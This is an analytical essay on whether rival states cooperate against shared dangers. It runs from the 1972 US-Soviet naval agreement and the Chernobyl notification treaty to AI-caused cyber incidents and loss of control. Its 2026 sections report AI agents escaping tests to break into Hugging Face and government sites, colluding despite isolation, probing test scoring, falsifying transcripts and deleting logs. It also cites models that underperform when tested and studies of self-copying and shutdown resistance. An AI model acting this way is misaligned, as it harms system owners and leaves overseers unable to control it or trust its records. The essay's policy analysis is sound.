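In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet destroyers on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Soviet and American publications each blamed the other country, as *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (2020) recounts. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy fire on Soviet ships that challenged it this way. President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks in April 1968. The next month a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at an American carrier, killing its whole crew, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012). Even so, Moscow did not accept the offer until November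 1970.

Winkler considers several reasons for the change of mind. The Soviet navy had grown so fast that it was giving modern warships to captains in their early thirties. At a reception in Leningrad in 1971, a senior Soviet officer told an American delegate that his navy feared what some of them might do. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown and was vulnerable to harassment. And an agreement would oblige the world's strongest navy to treat the Soviet navy as an equal, which would raise its standing abroad and among the other Soviet armed services. So the Soviets may have wanted the agreement partly for a relative gain. The Americans signed anyway, although Pedrozo later cited the prestige such an agreement confers as a reason not to offer one to China.

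Naval staffs negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions and avoided political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. After the first session, Kissinger told Nixon in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* that it had gone well partly because the Soviets were willing to put off issues that the Americans were not prepared to discuss. The main dispute was over a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances between the two navies' ships and aircraft. The Americans refused because fixed distances would hamper their intelligence collection and might set a precedent for negotiations on the law of the sea. The Soviets signed the agreement without fixed distances on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's summit in Moscow.

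The rules require ships near each other to keep clear and use agreed signals, and forbid them to hinder a formation or a ship that is launching aircraft. A ship may spy on another but must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics above them. According to FAS's summary of the agreement, each side should also normally give three to five days' notice of any action that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

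Complaints went through naval attachés instead of foreign ministries, and officers from the two navies met once a year to discuss them. Winkler thinks these two provisions were essential to the agreement's survival, according to a review of his book on the subject (McKinney 2019, *Incidents at Sea*).

The theory of repeated games gives a reason to agree with him. When a captain cuts across a rival's bow, the rival's crew sees it, so each side nearly always knows when the other has cheated. As in the two-state model, that makes it much easier for rivals who will meet again to keep an agreement. The annual meeting then gave the navies a milder way to respond than ramming. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at a review, and that the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.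 Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes both remarks. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, an American diplomat who attended reviews in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish the pilot.

The agreement did not affect the size of either fleet or what it carried, and it applied only on the high seas. In 1988 the United States sent two warships through waters just off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed both. At that summer's review, the senior American officer agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such operations were needlessly provocative. He later recommended that the United States back off, and it did.

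### Did the rules reduce the incidents?

According to Pedrozo, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement came into force. He took these figures from a 2009 article by a retired admiral, not from naval records, so they are best treated as rough. What counted as an incident may also have changed, since the navies had previously disagreed about what was dangerous and the agreement gave them a list of forbidden acts. Other accounts also describe a decline. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and Winkler's research found that they had become fewer and less severe. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the American side. McKinney criticises Winkler for using almost no Russian sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers would have agreed.

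Even if the fall was real, the agreement may not have caused it. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were pursuing détente, a general relaxation of tension, and friendlier governments might have told their captains to behave better anyway. Governments also tend to sign such agreements after a few unusually bad years, which are likely to be followed by better ones even without an agreement.

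The periods when relations worsened again are therefore more informative. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in another Arab-Israeli war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was a harder test. The following April, the Americans complained of eight Soviet violations against a single ship, the *Harlan County*, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets could then claim the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy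 had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews continued even after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. If détente alone had reduced incidents, they should have returned to roughly their old level by then, but in 1985 Lehman still described them as far below it. So the agreement probably had an effect of its own, although its size is hard to estimate without yearly figures from both navies.

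But the agreement has not been enough by itself. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* lists unsafe Russian manoeuvres from 2016 onwards, while the agreement was still in force, including fighters harassing an American destroyer in the Baltic. The rules seem to work when both governments want to avoid a collision more than they want to intimidate each other.

Yuan Zhang of Wuhan University is more sceptical. In the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he argues that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic aims, and that the agreement merely changed the form of their confrontation. The American refusal to accept fixed distances supports his first point. But both sides are still better off if the new form involves fewer collisions between warships.

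### Chernobyl and the Early Notification Convention, 1986

Early on 26 April 1986, a safety test went wrong at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Explosions tore open the reactor, and a fire sent radioactive material into the atmosphere for days. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on 27 April but did not tell foreign governments or the wider Soviet public.

On the morning of 28 April 1986, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. The staff first suspected their own reactor, but other Swedish monitoring stations also reported high readings, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, where officials at first denied knowing of any accident. That evening the Soviet news agency, TASS, admitted in a few sentences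 that there had been one.

The silence did practical harm, because a country can keep cows off contaminated grass and hand out iodine tablets only if it knows in time that a radioactive cloud is coming. In May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international early warning system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, adopted a treaty at a special session in September and opened it for signature on the 26th, five months after the explosion. It came into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Declarations published by the IAEA show that China agreed to apply the treaty before that date because it considered nuclear safety urgent, but refused to be bound by the treaty's procedures for settling disputes.

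The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law, requires a state to tell other countries promptly, directly or through the IAEA, about an accident that might affect them, including what happened, when and where. Under article 1, the duty applies if the accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The article covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste stores, the transport of nuclear material and radioactive power sources on spacecraft.

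The list does not include nuclear weapons. Another article allows states to report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, declared that they would voluntarily report accidents involving weapons. The duty to report therefore covers a submarine's reactor but not its warheads, which only the declarations cover.

The convention made notification a legal duty, but the state where an accident happens still judges first whether it matters to other countries. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists compared the readings and concluded that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia's southern Urals. Russia denied this, and no government reported an accident. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to be dangerous, so a government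 could argue that the duty did not apply. Chernobyl suggests that neighbours' ability to detect an accident themselves is a better safeguard. Once a radioactive cloud has crossed the border, a government that keeps quiet gains only a day or two and loses some of its credibility.

### What the four agreements have in common

The accident agreements that people remember make cooperation look easier than it was. Experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss preventing surprise attacks and went home without an agreement. In 2000, when relations were much better than in the Cold War, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing missile warning data, but it never opened. A fair estimate of how often shared dangers lead rivals to cooperate would have to count such failures, as well as dangers that nobody proposed to discuss, and there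 is no complete list of either.

Three of the four agreements also followed a scare, although the ideas for them already existed. Proposals for a hotline were four years old when the missile crisis began. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting cross-border accidents in January 1985, more than a year before Chernobyl. The scares seem to have changed how likely governments thought an accident was. In the two-state model, a government that expects more harm will take precautions even when hostility is higher. Learning this way is risky because the first accident must be frightening enough to persuade both governments but small enough that they can still negotiate. The 1971 agreement is a partial exception, but it came out of talks the two sides were already holding.

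All four agreements were narrow, and none limited weapons. This probably helped, since neither side had to work out whether it was giving up more than the other. Professionals from both sides did much of the work on the later three: arms control delegations in 1971, naval officers in 1972 and nuclear specialists in 1986. They could often discuss a badly flown aircraft or a leaking reactor without settling who was to blame for the Cold War. The hotline was different because its designers meant it for the two leaders, who brought their political disputes to it.

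The narrowness also meant that the agreements mostly concerned warnings, signals and conduct, and did little about the costly precautions that prevent accidents in the first place. Each superpower decided for itself how carefully to guard its warheads, and the 1986 convention required governments to report reactor accidents but not to build safer reactors. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

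## Are cyber incidents caused by AI a shared danger?

A cyber accident caused by AI can spread between rival states because they run much of the same software, so a program that disables computers in one country can disable them in the other. An accident can also hurt both states if one mistakes it for an attack. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, Beijing might think that Washington had sent it and retaliate.

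### How harm spreads through shared software

The WannaCry attack of 2017, which did not involve AI, shows how far harm can spread through shared software. Starting on 12 May, it locked the files on Windows computers, demanded a ransom and copied itself to other machines without anyone having to open anything. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

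WannaCry also hit Russia and China, which North Korea had good reason not to harm. In Russia, it infected about 1,000 computers at the Interior Ministry, and the mobile operator MegaFon and the state railway also reported infections. In China, many PetroChina petrol stations could not take electronic payments, and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 counted more than 29,000 infected institutions. China was by far North Korea's largest trading partner, so its petrol stations were probably not an intended target. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated the worldwide losses at about $4 billion.

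NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread from Ukrainian offices to multinational companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It also spread back into Russia, where the oil company Rosneft, the steelmaker Evraz and the bank Home Credit reported trouble. Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, told *Wired* in 2018 that the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Like Cyence's figure, this is a rough estimate, not a count of losses victims reported.

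People released both programs on purpose, so neither case was fully an accident, but the programs probably spread in ways those people did not intend. NotPetya shows that such harm can return to the country it came from, but not that the harm there is costly. Rosneft said it had switched to a backup system and kept producing oil, while Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. Russia's exposure seems to have been too small to deter its government, since American prosecutors later charged officers of the same military unit with disrupting the 2018 Winter Olympics.

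An accident in July 2024 gives more reason to doubt that such incidents are a shared danger. A faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines in many countries cancelled flights. The update did little damage in China because few Chinese organisations used CrowdStrike's product. The Chinese government has told state-owned companies to replace foreign software with Chinese products. As American and Chinese computers come to run more different software, an accident in one country is less likely to spread to the other.

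### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies reported that their own agents had broken into outside systems or tried to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, as the most severe incident his company had found. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. In a longer technical report, OpenAI adds that they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

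OpenAI let staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

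OpenAI could have stopped the Hugging Face breach earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June, for example, staff traced an internal alarm to the same kind of test but decided they did not need to stop it, a decision that a rival state could not have seen.

The Australian case took much longer to become public. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It reached non-public statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the government in September by emailing a public address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on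 breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that staff checked that inbox only once a day, and the agency took another five days to tell Australia's cyber security centre. OpenAI's agents also reached several Australian state services, including a health reporting system in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*.

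The incidents on American government websites were milder. An agent tried and failed to break into the Education Department's site, according to security researchers cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Another used login details it found online to collect Census Bureau data that was already public, and others posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on a forum. OpenAI said none of this amounted to a breach.

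| Where the agents went | When | When OpenAI told the victim | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |
| **Medicare statistics website** | 18 June | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, in late September |
| **US government websites** | Summer | By late September | The *New York Times*, on 25 September |

In all three cases, someone other than OpenAI told the public first. The same happened when OpenAI's agents set up a message board on a German wiki. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). American law did not require OpenAI to disclose any of these incidents. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that by 25 September the company had notified "dozens" of organisations of possible effects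 on their systems and expected its review to take months.

Other developers have had similar accidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had disclosed break-ins at three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of its models had also published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Of all these cases, this came closest to spreading the way WannaCry did, though on a tiny scale. Meta and Google have also reported that their agents acted in unintended ways, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*.

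Governments can cause such accidents too. OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused incidents during tests run by outside organizations, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had deliberately given the agents internet access. If an American government body ran a test that went wrong and the agents reached systems in China, the US government could not say that a private company was responsible.

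The Australian and German cases crossed a border, but both involved allies of the United States. No publicly reported case has involved an American developer's agent breaking into a Chinese system, or the reverse. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the known cases came out slowly. The known cases also did far less damage than WannaCry or NotPetya. They show that agents can break into systems their operators never meant them to touch, but they do not yet show that such an accident would seriously hurt two countries.

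### When an accident looks like an attack

Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after they had left Hugging Face's systems.

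Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked Washington on 16 July whether an American AI agent had caused the incident. The US government could have checked with OpenAI, honestly answered no and been wrong. When the truth came out a few days later, Beijing would have had some reason to think the answer was a lie.

Admitting that an AI agent caused an incident might not settle the matter, because a state that had sent the agent on purpose would also call it an accident. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a rival government would be harder to convince. Records of what the agent did could help, but agents sometimes interfere with records, and deleted logs look like espionage to a victim. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Asymmetric Security, a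 digital forensics company, reported that OpenAI's agents had deleted access logs or put them out of reach while collecting data from 55 websites, including that of the International Energy Agency in Paris. Asymmetric Security could not tell whether the agents were hiding their tracks or working around the limits of a test, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*.

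Governments also interpret a break-in in light of what else is happening at the time. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young hacker in Israel. The suspicion between the United States and China now has a more specific basis. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had got into American power, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denies this. If a stray Chinese AI agent turned up in an American water company's network, investigators would probably assume it was part of the same campaign.

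Some evidence also suggests that retaliation is unlikely. Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a task force and a parliamentary inquiry. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that few led to serious escalation. But most of those operations were spying or minor disruption, which governments had learned to expect from each other. Governments would find it much harder to show restraint if an agent cut off a city's electricity during a crisis over Taiwan.

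### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

The two governments returned to the subject because of a new AI model, not the break-ins. In spring 2026, before any of the break-ins became public, Anthropic withheld the model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. AISI had already reported in December 2025 that AI models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

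When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to American export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times. In May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, officials told the same newspaper that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. Lawder reported for Reuters on 14 May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

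As with the Cold War agreements, a scare seems to have made governments take more interest in an old idea. This scare was about what a model could do rather than about an accident, and each side could be alarmed for its own reasons. Bessent said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Joe Biden, told the *Los Angeles Times* that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". China could fear that criminals would use such a model, which gives Washington a reason to help, but it could also fear that the United States would use one, which does not.

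### Why the two sides' interests differ

States also use the ability to find and exploit software flaws as a weapon. The US National Security Agency had discovered the Windows flaw that let WannaCry spread, and kept it for its own use. Outsiders obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix that many organisations had not installed. If the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, British hospitals and Chinese petrol stations would have been safer, but American spies would have lost a way into other countries' computers. China faces a similar choice. Since 2021 it has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that its intelligence services use the reports.

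This makes some precautions a much greater burden than they appear. If giving up a weapon raised the cost of care from 30 to 60 in the two-state model, the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

AI agents can serve as weapons too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations worldwide, and that the model had done most of the work. China denied involvement.

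The two governments also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Frudd (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) His claim doesn't fit the 2026 break-ins, since all the developers named in them were American. Criminals can download many Chinese models and remove their safeguards, so he may have meant only deliberate attacks. But the deliberate attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025 used an American model.

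Bessent's remedy was for American companies to stay at the frontier of AI and supply the country's defences. If that works, the United States can avoid the harm on its own and has less reason to bargain with rivals over it. The remedy might work against a criminal with a weaker model, but it would do nothing about an American company's own agents, which were at the frontier when they broke into Hugging Face.

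Chinese officials could draw the opposite conclusion from the same year's events. If American developers cause most of the accidents, China would benefit if they took more care but could offer little in return. That imbalance may not last, since Chinese developers are building agents too. For now, it gives Beijing a reason to ask for American precautions, though Washington would have reason to suspect that the request is meant to slow American developers down.

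### What earlier cyber agreements achieved

The United States has made three notable agreements on cyber operations with its main rivals.

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a phone line between senior security officials and regular exchanges between their countries' computer emergency teams. They also agreed to send urgent questions about suspicious cyber activity through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up in the 1980s to exchange missile notices. American newspapers later reported that Obama's 2016 warning about election hacking went through these centres, not over the leaders' hotline. Russia denied the hacking. A line for asking about suspicious events is useful if the government being asked doesn't know the answer or wants to answer truthfully. In 2016 Russia probably knew the answer and did not want to give it. The line also did not prevent the NotPetya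 cyberattack in 2017.

In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to give its own companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, or American charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014, may have contributed more to the fall than the agreement did. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the US government now believes that its cyber agreements with China under Obama put American companies at a disadvantage.

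The agreement fits the earlier argument that a promise in a prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty behind it. Before Xi's visit in 2015, the Obama administration had signaled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. The restraint lasted for a while under that threat, then weakened as relations worsened and other disputes, such as tariffs, took priority.

Also in 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations. For example, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The experts also advised governments to consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible. The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December. The same month, hackers cut off electricity to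 more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack. The norms had no inspectors or penalties, so a government lost little by breaking them.

### Accidents, gangs and governments

All three agreements ran into trouble over deliberate government actions, so they provide little evidence of how rivals would handle an accident that neither wanted.

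Rival states can cooperate more easily on preventing accidents by AI agents because many of the precautions do not weaken their own hackers. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by isolating its test agents more strictly and monitoring them more closely. These steps take time and money, but they don't stop a government from spying on its rivals. Neither country gains much when a company's agent breaks into a foreign system by mistake, and both would rather not fight over it.

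Attacks by criminals and other non-state groups also give the two countries some common ground. In November 2023 a ransomware gang hit the New York arm of China's largest bank, ICBC, and disrupted trading in American government bonds. But cooperation against these groups can be fragile when one side has less to fear from them. Russia tolerated ransomware gangs for years, and some of them designed their software to avoid computers set to Russian. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of one gang, REvil, at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended.

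A government that uses an AI agent to spy on its rival or prepare to disable its power grid intends to harm that rival, so a shared fear of accidents gives it no reason to stop. Washington and Beijing could still agree about stray agents, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on how to avoid collisions while their ships went on spying on each other. An agreement on AI agents would be harder because it is more difficult to tell who is responsible for an agent, whereas a captain could usually see the other ship and its flag.

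## Is losing control of an AI system a shared danger?

As far as anyone has reported, the developers involved in the break-ins of 2026 could still switch their agents off. Researchers who study loss of control worry about a system that nobody can switch off, and many people who want the United States and China to cooperate think this is the danger the two countries most clearly share. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. The three Americans, two of them former officials, went to argue that AI poses risks neither country can manage alone.

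The argument usually runs like this:

1. An AI system that escapes its operators has no loyalty to their state.
2. The harm it does crosses borders.
3. Neither state can shield itself from that harm.
4. So each state has a reason to want the other's AI systems to be safe.

Any of the three premises could be false even if the other two are true, and how plausible they are depends on how severe the loss of control is.

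### How badly can control fail?

In the broad sense, operators lose control whenever they cannot readily stop or correct a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a stricter definition. It covers only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its plans for emergencies on the difference between those two outcomes. With the milder failures that have already happened, that makes three grades:

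- Overreach: an agent goes beyond its task, and its operators stop it.
- Persistence: an agent keeps running on other people's machines after its operators try to stop it, and removing it costs a great deal.
- Disempowerment: AI systems take important decisions out of human hands, and people can never take them back.

Disempowerment need not mean extinction. People might live on with about as much say over their future as cattle have over a farm.

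There is less evidence for the more serious grades of loss of control. Overreach happened repeatedly in 2026, and investigators have many of the records. The evidence for persistence comes mainly from laboratories. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that Meta's Llama, an American model, had made a working copy of itself in half of its trials, and Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, in nine-tenths. The researchers had told the models to do it and given them the tools. A runaway agent would also need computers to run on, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use.

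Some of this evidence is already out of date. The report, published in February 2026, said agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control, because they reliably failed on longer tasks. It also noted that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests leading models, reported the same month in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

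Researchers are now looking for measurable warning signs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking abilities that an AI system would need before it could escape human control, such as copying itself without help and resisting shutdown. Measuring these abilities is difficult partly because models now regularly detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low score may therefore understate what a model can do.

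Nobody has direct evidence of disempowerment, and any such evidence would come too late to use. The case for expecting it is an extrapolation. AI systems would have to become capable of defeating human oversight and tend to use that ability, and people would have to give them enough access to succeed. Experts disagree about whether all of this will happen. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous systems first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" and that people can keep control of it with familiar methods, such as audits and limits on what a system may do.

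A common reply to the doubters is that the harm would be so great that even a small chance of it matters. That is true, but how much it matters depends on how small the chance is. On average, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10,000 is as bad as losing 100 for certain, while a 1 in 100,000 chance is only as bad as losing 0.1. At present nobody can reliably tell those two cases apart. The doubters have therefore shown why two reasonable governments might want to spend very different amounts on preventing disempowerment, though not that governments should ignore it.

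### Whose side would an escaped system be on?

OpenAI's agents broke into an American company and probed American and Australian government websites, even though OpenAI is itself American. The agents targeted sites that had something useful for their task, regardless of country.

So the first premise is true in the sense that a state can't count on its own escaped systems not to harm it. But an escaped system could still harm one state much more than the other, because it keeps doing what it learned in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. If a military trained an agent to find weak points in its rival's power stations and then lost control of it, the agent might well go on attacking those power stations.

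Some people might also free an AI system on purpose, a few out of malice and others because they have grown attached to a chatbot and think its restrictions are wrong. Such people could live in either country, and neither government could be sure of stopping its own. The two countries therefore share this danger more evenly than one that comes only from military laboratories.

### Would the harm cross borders?

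Whether losing control of an AI system would endanger other countries depends largely on what people have connected the system to. If an AI system ran a city's water supply and had no link to the outside world, its failure could be terrible for the city without harming anyone abroad. A system with internet access and permission to rent computing power could do damage in other countries within minutes.

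People can also lose control without any AI system spreading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can cause people to lose control even if no AI gains it. If a faulty AI system scrambled a country's bank and tax records so badly that the government could no longer collect revenue or pay its soldiers, neither the government nor anyone else would have much control. The country's rival might suffer somewhat from lost trade, but it might also see an opportunity. Similarly, if officials gradually came to rely on AI advice until they couldn't manage without it, each society would mostly be doing this to itself.

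Many failures could stay local, as most have so far. That is less likely when an agent survives by copying itself to any machine it can reach, because those machines may be in other countries. Copies spread across several countries would also be harder to remove.

### Could the leader protect itself alone?

A state can do a good deal by itself to guard against overreach. It can fix known flaws, require better passwords and keep its most important systems off the internet.

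An agent that persists abroad is harder to keep out. If copies are running in ten countries, each government can seize only the servers on its own territory. If nine governments remove every copy and the tenth does nothing, the agent could spread back to the nine, so the clean-up follows the weakest-link rule. A government could instead cut its country off from foreign networks. China, which already filters internet traffic at its borders, could probably do this more easily than the United States, but either would lose a lot of business.

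American officials have a different reason to think they can manage alone. In late September Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that its AI would be "very, very safe" (quoted in Yadav, *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'*). If the country with the best AI could use it to find and disable any system that escaped anywhere, safety would follow the best-shot rule, and the leader would not need its rival's help.

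That is possible, but like Bessent's plan for cyber defence, it might not work against a system from the leader's own laboratories. The defenders would also have to protect every important network, while the escaped system would need only one way in. A lead is more useful as a source of time, because a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on extra testing and still be ahead. But Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, so he does not seem to plan to use the American lead that way.

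The third premise is true almost by definition for disempowerment, because no state could have shielded itself if AI systems had permanently taken control from everyone. This makes the argument that the danger is shared very strong, but it does not make disempowerment any more likely.

| | Evidence so far | Does it harm both states? | Can one state shield itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overreach** | Documented cases in 2026 | Sometimes, and usually one more than the other | To a large extent |
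| **Persistence** | Laboratory tests | Probably, though unevenly | Partly, at a high price |
| **Disempowerment** | Arguments and extrapolation | Yes, if it happens | No |

Advocates of cooperation sometimes cite evidence for the top row of this table to support claims about the stakes in the bottom row. The break-ins of 2026 make worse failures somewhat more believable, but they don't show that both countries would lose everything.

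### What Chinese officials say

The Chinese government talks about the danger more often than the American one, and in stronger terms. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The framework does not rule out a sudden leap in which AI systems acquire outside resources, copy themselves and seek power, with a risk of their "vying with humanity for control" (English text in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Its remedies include "circuit breakers" that would let people shut a system down in an extreme situation.

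Xi Jinping has made the same point in person. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, and it chose the statements because they are encouraging. But Xi said much the same at the White House in September and, Rediff reports, in Shenzhen in November.

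Chinese researchers have studied the subject for some time. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month over the previous six months on the safety of the most advanced AI, and identified 11 main research groups. In February 2026, a think tank under China's industry ministry added loss of control and deception to its standard safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

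However, the framework is not binding, and not everyone close to the government is very worried. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

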